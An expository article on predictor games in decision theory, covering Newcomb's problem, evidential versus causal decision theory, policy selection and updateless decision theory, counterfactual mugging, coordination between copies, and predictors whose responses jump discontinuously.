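# Choosing a Policy Rather Than an Act in Predictor Games, and the Problem of Discontinuous Strategies

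## Predictor games, acts and policies

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. In most textbook problems, the payoff depends on the agent's act and on the state of the world, and the state of the world does not depend on what sort of agent is choosing. In a predictor game it does, because a person or mechanism has predicted how the agent chooses and set part of the payoff accordingly. Two agents who perform the same act can therefore fare differently because the predictor expected different things of them. Some philosophers conclude that we should evaluate the agent's whole rule for choosing in such a game. Others think that once the prediction has been made, only the act is left to decide.

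### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known predictor game, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

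| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dollars stand for units of utility here, so $2,000 is exactly twice as good as $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, treating the act itself as evidence. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the million, for an expectation of $990,000. An agent who takes both has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expectation of $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

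Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. By the time of the choice, the predictor has already settled what is in the opaque box. If it holds the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing, so the causal decision theorist takes both. David Lewis defended this choice in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* on the ground that he would have been $1,000 poorer had he left the transparent box behind. His title is the taunt that one-boxers, who get the millions, direct at two-boxers. Causal theorists' standard reply, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem happens to reward irrationality, and that one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper.

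The argument for two-boxing looks inevitable partly because of how the table divides the possibilities. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw it with one column for a correct prediction and one for a mistaken one. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice pays more in both columns. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. Both tables describe the same game, and the dispute is over whether a merely statistical link between act and prediction should affect the choice.

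Nozick gave a reason to think that it should not. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Nozick described a person who would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, and who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the men died of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a scholarly bent. Choosing the academic life would therefore be evidence of carrying the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since nobody's choice of career changes who his father is. But he cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it, and that whoever draws the parallel must explain why the hard case seems less clear.

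Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate among philosophers without a consensus, and argues for taking both boxes.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is far from infallible. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that EDT favours one box when the predictor is right with a probability above 0.5005, the point at which both acts have an expectation of $500,500. Neal can therefore maintain that Newcomb problems are feasible without any fantastic elements.

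### Acts and policies

An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as taking both boxes this afternoon. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an act, or a probability for each act, for each thing the agent might observe. Newcomb's agent always sees the same scene, so a policy for this problem can be described by a single number p, the probability of taking one box. Always one-boxing gives p = 1, always two-boxing gives p = 0, and any value in between is a mixed policy, which leaves the act to chance. Deciding by a fair coin toss, for example, gives p = 1/2. If the opaque box had a window, the agent could see whether it was full or empty, and a policy would need a number for each case.

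In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues treat the policy as what the agent decides and the act as a draw from it. They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that picks at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they behave the same way around it on both kinds of day, and the careful days are presumably better overall, with fewer accidents and only a little lost time. But a car that always drives carefully becomes known for it. People cut in front of it, its trips grow much longer, and part of the safety gain disappears. Comparing the two kinds of day is therefore sound for a car that randomizes, but it poorly predicts how a car that is careful every day would fare.

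A Newcomb predictor, too, can respond either to the act or to the policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee. Their own predictor knows p but not how the coin will land. They think this is more realistic for artificial agents, whose source code may reveal the probabilities with which they choose.

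### The dependence function

The dependence function F goes from the agent's policy to the predictor's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, F(p) is the probability that the opaque box is full when the agent's policy is p. The expected payoff of that policy is

U(p) = 1,000,000·F(p) + 1,000·(1 − p).

The agent always takes the opaque box, so it receives the million with probability F(p). It receives the extra thousand only when it takes both boxes, which happens with probability 1 − p.

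Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define F far more generally, as a function that takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for every part of the environment that depends on the agent's policy, whether through prediction or through similarity between two minds. U(p) is what they call ex ante expected utility, which is the expected payoff of a policy, judged before any observation and including the effect of the predictor's response to that policy. Policy selection means choosing the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility and then following it.

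In the simplest case, F(p) = p, the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the probability that the agent takes one box. Then U(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

| Policy p | Chance that the box is full | One-boxing, chance held fixed | Two-boxing, chance held fixed | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
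| 0.9 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

In every row, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, while the payoff in the last column rises as the agent moves towards one-boxing. A causal decision theorist compares the payoffs within a row. The box is full with some probability f, which the agent's choice cannot now affect, so the agent should maximise 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − p), which falls by $1,000 as p goes from 0 to 1. Under policy selection, F changes with p, and the payoff rises by $999,000 over the same range. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about whether an agent standing in front of the boxes may treat F as varying with the choice.

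A less reliable predictor reduces the slope. Cooper and colleagues work through one that is right 75% of the time. It could toss a coin. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. That gives F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p and U(p) = 251,000 + 499,000p, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000. For an accuracy of a, the slope of F is 2a − 1. Moving p from 0 to 1 gains $1,000,000(2a − 1) and costs $1,000, so it pays whenever a is above 0.5005. Gardner's readers found the same threshold for EDT, and the two approaches agree in this game.

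The phrase "ex ante" can be read in two ways, though. Cooper and colleagues condition on the policy, asking what payoff to expect given that the agent has it. A causal theorist can also evaluate commitments in advance, but by asking which would have the best effects. The answer then depends on when and how the predictor works. If it reads the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can influence the prediction, so CDT still favours two-boxing, even as a plan made years ahead.

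If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, a causal decision theorist may well agree that the agent should cultivate a disposition to one-box. The theorist can still insist that one-boxing is irrational when the agent chooses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation of disposition from act. In their functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

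### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate from it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to decision theory. To test a policy, we assume the agent will follow it, work out how the predictor will have responded, and compare the acts with that response held fixed. The policy passes if every act to which it gives a positive probability is among the best available.

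With F(p) = p, the policy of always one-boxing fails the test because the box is certain to be full and taking both would add $1,000. Every mixed policy also fails, since the agent sometimes takes one box when two would pay more. Only p = 0 passes, at least for an agent who is sure it is not a simulation inside the predictor, and p = 0 has the lowest ex ante expected utility of any policy.

The same policy sometimes meets both standards. In Death in Damascus, a problem due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts the man's policy, goes to the city where he expects the man to be. Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0, and let Death choose Damascus with the same probability q as the man does. The man survives if they end up in different cities, so his expected payoff is 20q(1 − q). It is 0 if he settles on either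 city and reaches its maximum of 5 at q = 1/2. An even chance is also the only ratifiable policy, because any other leaves one city safer than the other.

Bell and colleagues proved that programs that learn a value for each act and come to prefer the act with the highest value can settle only on ratifiable policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as motivation for decision procedures that evaluate policies more directly.

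### Continuity and where it can fail

A function is continuous if one can keep the change in its output as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. It has a discontinuity, or jump, where arbitrarily small changes in its input can change its output by at least some fixed amount.

When F(p) = p, the graph of F is a continuous straight line, and an agent who moves from p = 0.50 to p = 0.51 raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point. If the predictor instead fills the box only when p is above one half, the graph jumps from 0 to 1 just after p = 0.5. The box is empty at p = 0.5 and full at p = 0.5001, and moving the second policy closer to 0.5 does not shrink this difference as long as p stays above 0.5.

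Bell and colleagues show that a game whose payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the policy always has a best policy and at least one ratifiable policy, though these can be different policies, as in Newcomb's problem. If the payoffs or transitions are discontinuous, the game may have no best policy or no ratifiable policy.

Jumps can enter a predictor game at three points. One is the predictor's response to the policy, when F has a jump. Nozick's predictor is an example, because it left the box empty for anyone it expected to randomise.

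Another is the agent's response to the prediction. If the predictor announces its prediction before the agent acts, a response rule r maps that prediction to the probability that the agent performs the predicted act. A prediction that is correct once announced is a fixed point of r, a value that r maps to itself. If r is discontinuous, it may have no fixed point. For example, if the agent takes both boxes when the announced probability of one-boxing is above one half, and takes one box otherwise, every prediction the predictor could announce is wrong.

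A theory's verdicts can also jump between similar cases. If the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor rises from 0.5004 to 0.5006, an evidential decision theorist switches from taking two boxes to taking one. That switch matters little, because at either accuracy the worse act's expected value is only $200 below the better one's. A switch is harder to justify when the two acts are far apart in value on both sides of the threshold.

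## Why single choices can fail where a policy succeeds

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the prediction before choosing. In other predictor games, the agent observes something first and can then decide in two ways. It can update its beliefs on the observation and pick the act that now looks best, as decision theory ordinarily recommends. Or it can use policy selection and do what the best policy prescribes for that observation. The two methods normally lead to the same act when nobody predicts the agent, but with a predictor they can lead to different acts, and an agent who updates can lose a great deal.

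### Choosing after the observation

In a problem due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert with no money on him, and a driver who is an excellent judge of character pulls over. She will take him to town if and only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 once they arrive. Once he is in town, paying can't make him any safer, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT agrees, because he already knows that the driver rescued him and paying would give him no further evidence of it. But the driver foresees this reasoning and leaves anyone who would follow it stranded in the desert.

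Suppose his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, and let q be the probability that he pays if he reaches town. If the driver rescues him with probability q, then

U(q) = q(1,000,000 − 10,000q),

which rises from 0 at q = 0 to $990,000 at q = 1. Once he is in town, his expected payoff is 1,000,000 − 10,000q, which is highest at q = 0. The two expressions differ only in the factor q at the front. That factor is his chance of rescue, and updating replaces it with 1. The driver need not be perfect, either. If she is right with probability a, paying is worth 990,000a and refusing is worth 1,000,000(1 − a), so payers do better whenever a is above about 0.5025.

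The hitchhiker who pays has at least had his ride. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent pays and gets nothing at all. Omega, an imaginary predictor of perfect honesty and accuracy, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. For an agent who pays with probability q when asked,

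U(q) = ½(−100q) + ½(10,000q) = 4,950q.

Before the coin is tossed, always paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, and always refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin lands tails, an agent who updates on that result sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing.

Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay. An agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing, and would then pay Omega to avoid the larger loss. But this agent hears of the game only after the toss. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already written about much the same problem in 2007, and credited it to a philosopher named Korff.

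Readers of Nesov's post tried to bring the case closer to ordinary life. In one version, a sweepstakes company comes to your house with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, at $100 each. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the losing ticket and asks for his $100 back. Two readers thought you would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another pointed out that repaying Bob also helps preserve a friendship, a reason that doesn't apply to paying Omega.

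Another reply introduced "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another reader answered that a being who rewards people for paying is roughly as likely as No-mega, so the two should about cancel out. Perhaps they do, but the example shows that a policy's ex ante value, such as the $4,950, depends on a prior, the probabilities that the agent gave to the various games before observing anything. Policy selection needs that prior even after an observation has ruled out most of the possibilities it covers.

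In a symmetric version of the game, the payer comes out ahead for certain, not only on average. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent who pays on both sides always ends up with $9,900, so one who has seen tails can't dismiss the gain as an irrelevant average. An agent who refuses on both sides ends up with nothing, although refusing saves $100 whichever way the coin lands.

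*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes a general case for policy selection, using the example of a researcher who can read an agent's source code. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each, and will release it only if quite sure that the agent will then pay $100 million to have it deactivated. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent who updates on the release and follows CDT pays. The researcher can predict this and therefore releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher has no such assurance and does not release it, so the agent never faces the demand.

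The general argument for selecting policies is that an agent that does so can choose to update on everything it sees if that is the best policy, while an agent that always updates can't adopt a different policy when that would be better. So policy selection never does worse, and it does better whenever the two methods disagree. This is close to a theorem, since the best member of a set is at least as good as any particular member. But the comparison uses ex ante expected utility, and whether it is rational to carry out the best policy after the observation is a separate dispute.

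The argument also assumes that the agent correctly accounts for the consequences of each policy. Soares and Fallenstein change the blackmail story so that the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code, taken before the agent could bind itself. An agent that chooses among policies by their causal effects alone still pays, for the same reason it would take both boxes against a predictor who had read its DNA at birth. An agent that instead uses the dependence function F to choose its policy refuses to pay.

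Soares and Fallenstein mention several forerunners of the idea. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in a 2004 paper, and Christopher Meacham made a similar proposal in 2010.

### The formal statement

Let X be the set of things that the agent might observe and A the set of acts. A pure policy π is a function from X to A. Write P(h | π) for the probability that events take the course h if the agent has policy π, with the predictor's response included, and u(h) for the utility of that course. The ex ante expected utility of π is

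U(π) = Σ P(h | π) u(h),

summed over all possible courses of events. Policy selection finds a policy π* that makes U as large as possible and, on observing x, performs π*(x). The observation tells the agent which entry of π* to look up. It plays no part in choosing π*. For mixed policies the definition is the same, with probabilities of acts in place of acts.

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached this rule in two steps. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives a string of data holding all its memories and sensory input, and must return an output. Dai's answer became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because it never updates its probabilities on the input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. On receiving input X, the algorithm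 considers each possible output Y and computes

Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where E ranges over courses of events and U(E) is the utility of each. M, which Dai called the "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that events take course E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm then returns the output with the highest total.

In counterfactual mugging this is enough. If the algorithm returns "pay" on the input "tails", the agent is equally likely to lose $100 or gain $10,000. The algorithm still counts the possible gain after seeing tails, so it pays.

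The algorithm now called version 1.0 evaluates one output for one input, whereas version 1.1 evaluates whole functions from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a complete map f instead of an input and an output, and the algorithm chooses the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) U(E) before it uses its input.

| Method | What the agent compares | How it uses the observation | Counterfactual mugging after tails |
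|---|---|---|---|
| Update, then choose | Acts | To discard the cases it rules out | Refuses: $0 against −$100 |
| UDT 1.0 | Outputs for the input received | To fix which output is under review | Pays: $4,950 against $0 |
| UDT 1.1 | Whole maps from inputs to outputs | To look up an entry in the best map | Pays: $4,950 against $0 |

Both versions of UDT lead to the same choices in counterfactual mugging and in its symmetric variant. If the agent pays with probability x after heads and y after tails, the symmetric game has an expected value of 4,950x + 4,950y. The best x doesn't depend on y, so an agent who optimises each choice separately ends up with the best policy. Dai had assumed that optimising choices separately would always produce the best policy. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) presents the counterexample that changed his mind.

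### Two copies that must choose differently

Two copies of the same algorithm run separately. One receives the input "1" and the other the input "2", and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies have the same preferences, and both care about the total. There are four pure policies.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
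| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The table shows that the right choice is the second or third policy. But a copy running version 1.0 that receives "1" has to work out what would happen if the algorithm returned A on "1". That depends on what the algorithm returns on "2", which its output on "1" doesn't determine.

If the copy assumes that the other is equally likely to answer A or B, each answer is worth $10. If it assumes that the two copies always answer alike, each answer is worth $0, and if it assumes that they always answer differently, each is worth $20. A and B tie under all three assumptions. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and they get nothing. If it breaks them by tossing a coin, they get $10 on average, half of the $20 available.

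Version 1.1 also faces a tie, but between two maps. Both copies run the same calculation on the same four maps before looking at their inputs, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same map, say "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up its own input in that map, and the copies collect $20. The alphabetical rule that made version 1.0 fail works here because the copies apply it to maps rather than to single choices.

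Dai described this as a straightforward fix for agents that share their source code and preferences, but it doesn't obviously extend to agents who want different things. He later asked what two otherwise identical agents should do if one successful combination of choices gives them 4 and 5, the other gives them 5 and 4, and failure gives them nothing. No single map is best for both agents, because each does better under a different combination.

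The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose that an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to ask for $20 on both sides. But if the agent thinks that its counterpart on the other side would ask for $20 with probability z, asking for $20 is worth 20z and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − z). An agent that puts z below one third therefore asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, which confirms its low estimate of z. Version 1.0 can do this, depending on its prior. Version 1.1 compares the payoffs of whole policies and asks for $20 on both sides.

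### What the right intuition would have to be

McAllister's definition doesn't specify where the mathematical intuition M comes from, and he used that freedom to defend version 1.0. The definition also doesn't require M to treat the two inputs alike. The coordination game is easy for an algorithm with the following beliefs.

| Input | Output under review | What the two copies would then do | Expected total |
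|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A on 1, B on 2 | $20 |
| 1 | B | B on 1, B on 2 | $0 |
| 2 | A | A on 1, A on 2 | $0 |
| 2 | B | A on 1, B on 2 | $20 |

The copy with input 1 answers A, the copy with input 2 answers B, and they win. So some agents of the first kind play the game correctly, and finding one doesn't strictly require version 1.1.

Nesov thought this was cheating. With a suitable M, version 1.0 can be made to perform any available act, even the worst, in any problem, so the existence of a winning M shows very little. M is supposed to stand for a general procedure that infers what would follow from each output in a given problem, not something the designer fills in after seeing which answer wins.

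McAllister answered with three conditions that M should meet in a problem this simple, none of which mentions winning. M should predict with certainty what follows from each output. Its prediction for the output actually chosen should be correct, and so should its prediction of what would have followed if someone had changed one copy's output and left the other alone. Together, these conditions rule out every losing pattern. If both copies answered A, for instance, the copy with input 1 would have to believe that answering B yields $20, and then it would not have answered A. Two intuitions meet all three conditions, one for each winning policy.

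Nesov asked in reply which of the two the agent would have. Nothing in the game favours either, so a reasoner without further information should be uncertain between them, and a copy that is evenly uncertain faces the tie again. McAllister was content to let the agent's builder decide with a tie-breaking rule, but he wasn't optimistic that his conditions would suffice in general. The game with $10 and $20 justifies his doubt. An agent who asks for $10 on both sides of the coin, and correctly believes that switching on one side would leave it with nothing, satisfies all three conditions but gets half of what it could have had. The conditions guarantee only that no single change would help. This is enough in Dai's game because every pattern with that property wins there.

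How badly version 1.0 does also depends on how it reasons. In another game, from a later forum discussion of the two versions, an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one obeys, and they get nothing if neither does. If a copy thinks the other will obey with probability z whatever it does, obeying is worth 100 + 400z and disobeying is worth 100z, so it obeys. But one way to make UDT precise is to have the agent rely only on what it can prove. A version 1.0 agent of this sort, told to press button 1, looks for a theorem giving the payoff if every copy told to press button 1 obeys. It may find none, because the payoff also depends on a copy told to press button 2. Version 1.1 looks for theorems about complete maps, which determine the payoff.

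### Two predictions about one agent

All of these coordination games contain a second copy or a second simulated choice. In their paper on functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses policies, but they let the agent choose acts to simplify the exposition. They explain in a footnote that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in multi-agent dilemmas. When a participant in an online discussion of the paper objected, Soares asked for a counterexample. He added that he and others had credited policy selection with many results that actually come from declining to update. For instance, an FDT agent refuses blackmail because of the effect its refusal has in the world where nobody blackmails it.

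The reply was an example with only one agent. The agent will learn the value of O, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and will then perform act 0 or act 1. O might be the answer to some mathematical question that nobody has worked out yet. A predictor who doesn't know O, but does know the agent's source code, predicts the probability x that the agent performs act 1 if O = 0, and the probability y that it performs act 1 if O = 1. The agent's utility depends only on those two predictions:

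U(x, y) = x − 100(x − y)².

The second term is never positive and x is at most 1, so U cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when x = y = 1. The best policy is therefore to perform act 1 whatever O is, and policy selection finds it immediately. The four pure policies have the following values.

| | Act 0 if O = 1 | Act 1 if O = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 0 if O = 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Act 1 if O = 0 | −99 | 1 |

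Suppose that the agent expects to perform act 0 in either case, so that x = y = 0. If it considers switching to act 1 for O = 0 alone, it finds that this would cost 99. Switching for O = 1 alone would cost 100. Each choice looks right given the other, and an agent that reviews its acts one at a time stays at 0, although switching both would bring it to 1. (A causal decision theorist who takes the predictions as already fixed has even less to go on, since the acts themselves earn nothing and all of them look equally good.)

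An agent can escape the trap through small changes in probability. With y held at 0, U = x − 100x², which peaks at 0.0025 when x = 0.005. This is the most the agent can gain by adjusting one probability, and adjusting y alone gains nothing. But once x is 0.005, the best y is also 0.005, which raises U to 0.005, and the best x is then 0.01. An agent that keeps adjusting the two probabilities in turn gains 0.005 per round and reaches x = y = 1 after two hundred rounds. So the agent stays trapped only if it treats each choice as one between definite acts, or stops adjusting too early. The example supports the commenter's claim that intervening on single choices, as CDT does, isn't guaranteed to solve the problem whereas policy selection is, but it doesn't support a stronger claim.

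Soares accepted the example and agreed that "only in multi-agent dilemmas" had been wrong. He then proposed the weaker claim that policy selection matters only where, to win, something like several instances of the agent, all running the same algorithm, must agree on a plan before any of them makes its observation. By this test, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes doesn't need policy selection, since each instance can work out what to do after seeing the boxes. Soares asked whether anyone knew of an exception.

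Another comment in the discussion suggests why exceptions are hard to find. It describes three versions of a problem. In the first, two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or button B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons. In the second, one person wakes up in the red room one day and in the blue room the next, with no memory of the day before. In the third, one person wakes up once, in one of the rooms, and a predictor works out which button that person would have pressed in the other. The same policy wins in all three versions, for example A in red and B in blue. The commenter concluded that coordination, amnesia and prediction raise the same set of problems.

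If so, Soares's weaker claim is probably true, but it excludes much less than it seems to. Any policy that covers two or more observations can be redescribed as a plan for a team with one member per observation and a shared payoff. Each member can decide alone when their contributions to that payoff simply add up, as they do in the symmetric mugging. The contributions in U(x, y) do not add up this way, because expanding the square produces the term 200xy, which makes the value of changing one probability depend on the other.

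Interaction of this kind can arise even with a single observation. Suppose that an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or attack a monster, which gives it 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent attacks. The agent's expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Never attacking yields 0.5 and always attacking yields 0, but attacking a quarter of the time yields 0.5625. The probability of attacking counts twice because it affects both what the agent does and what the monster expects, even though there is no second observation to coordinate with. A probability also counts twice in the absent-minded driver problem, because the driver comes to two intersections that look the same. Version 1.1, as McAllister writes it, compares maps whose outputs are definite, so it finds the better policy only if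 "attack with probability ¼" is among the outputs it may return.

Comparing whole policies also takes a lot of computation. With two acts and n possible observations there are 2ⁿ pure policies, and a predictor who knows what the agent would do in every case could assign any payoff to each of them. An agent that chooses between two acts ten times, and receives one yes-or-no signal between each act and the next, could face 1,023 different situations. That gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with more than 300 digits. No shortcut works for every game, because a game might reward exactly one policy and punish all the others equally, and then testing a bad policy would rule out only that policy.

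## Predictors whose response jumps

The first published version of Newcomb's problem comes close to being a game that rewards one policy and punishes all its near neighbours, although such a game sounds contrived. In 1969 Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise, whether by tossing a coin or by basing the choice on the colour of the next thing the agent sees. The dependence function is then F(1) = 1, with F(p) = 0 for every other p. An agent who is certain to take one box gets $1,000,000, while one who does so with probability 0.99 can expect $10, because the opaque box is empty and there is a 1% chance of also taking the visible $1,000.

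Neal sees no good reason for the clause. People often randomise when they play games, and a rule against it seems to Neal about as odd as a rule that empties the box for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. The clause's one use is to confine a sensible agent to the two pure policies in the standard table. Without it, we have to specify how the predictor responds to an agent with p = 0.7, which depends on what the predictor can read.

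### Reading the act or reading the probability

A predictor might foresee the act itself, including the result of any coin toss, by running a sufficiently detailed simulation. Some substitutes for a coin are even easier to foresee. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The result is effectively random to a person who has never done the sum, but a predictor who knows the number can work it out. Against a predictor who foresees the act, F(p) = p, and a fixed error rate only makes that line less steep. The payoff U(p) is then also a straight line, so its maximum is at one end and randomising gains nothing.

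Alternatively, the predictor may know p without knowing how the coin will land. It can then respond to p by any rule, and some of these rules are smooth. For example, it could fill the box with probability p, a rule that Neal credits to Scott Aaronson, and F would be the same straight line as before. The predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also reads the policy, and its response follows the less steep line of an imperfect predictor. With that paper's payoffs, the best policy is to two-box every time if the predictor's accuracy is below 0.55 and to one-box every time if it is above. F jumps only if the predictor converts p into a yes or a no.

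### A threshold at one half

The most natural yes-or-no rule is to fill the box if the agent is at least as likely to take one box as two. Then F(p) = 1 when p is at least 1/2, F(p) = 0 otherwise, and

U(p) = 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) for p ≥ 1/2,
U(p) = 1,000(1 − p) for p < 1/2.

On either side of the jump the payoff falls as p rises, so the agent does best with the lowest p that still keeps the box full. That is p = 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500 on average, because the agent always gets the million and also takes the visible $1,000 half the time. Always one-boxing is worth $500 less. If the threshold is t instead, the best policy is p = t, which is worth 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − t) dollars. For example, if the predictor fills the box for anyone with at least a 1% chance of one-boxing, an agent who takes both boxes 99% of the time gets $1,000,990 on average.

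If a prediction is correct only when it matches the agent's act, the threshold predictor is right about the agent with p = 1/2 only half the time. Neal mentions another standard, under which a prediction of one-boxing is correct if p is at least 1/2 and a prediction of two-boxing is correct if p is at most 1/2. The threshold predictor never errs by that standard.

A predictor's record of correctly predicted acts can also mislead. In one of Neal's examples, half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, and predicts each group's more likely act, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full. The prediction is then certain to be right if this participant randomly picks one box and certain to be wrong if they pick two. EDT's usual argument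 for one-boxing requires a link between the act and the contents of the box, and the 80% accuracy no longer provides one for this participant.

When p is exactly 1/2, either prediction counts as correct on the second standard, so accuracy doesn't determine what the predictor does. Suppose it fills the box only when p is greater than 1/2.

| Policy p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1,000,400 |
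| 0.51 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.501 | $1,000,499 |
| 0.5001 | $1,000,499.90 |
| 0.5 | $500 |

Now no policy is best. For any p above 1/2, the policy halfway between p and 1/2 pays slightly more. The payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls toward 1/2, but at p = 1/2 it is only $500.

### When a best policy exists

A best policy is guaranteed to exist if the set of policies is compact and the payoff U is upper semicontinuous. A set of policies is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set. The payoff is upper semicontinuous if, for every policy p and every ε > 0, all policies close enough to p have payoffs below U(p) + ε. This allows the payoff to drop suddenly as one moves away from p, but not to jump up.

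The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose payoffs approach the least upper bound of all payoffs. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy p*. If the payoff of p* were below the bound, policies arbitrarily close to p* would have payoffs higher by some fixed amount, which upper semicontinuity rules out. So the payoff of p* equals the bound.

The two threshold games differ only at the jump, p = 1/2. The condition holds if the predictor fills the box there, because the policy p = 1/2 then gets the higher of the two payoffs that meet at the jump, and it fails if the predictor leaves the box empty. Nozick's clause satisfies the condition, because always one-boxing pays more than any policy near it. A predictor that filled the box only for agents who randomise would violate it. The payoff would rise towards $1,001,000 as p fell towards 0, then drop to $1,000 at p = 0.

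There may also be no best policy because the set of available policies isn't compact. Suppose an agent's hand sometimes slips, and with practice the agent can make slips as rare as it likes but can't eliminate them. It can then choose any p below 1, but not p = 1. This agent has no best policy even against the ordinary predictor with F(p) = p, because more practice always helps.

The condition applies to the payoff, and F matters only through its effect on the payoff. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon who poisons the wine of anyone with any chance of drinking it. F jumps at zero chance of drinking, but the agent still has a best policy, which is never to drink.

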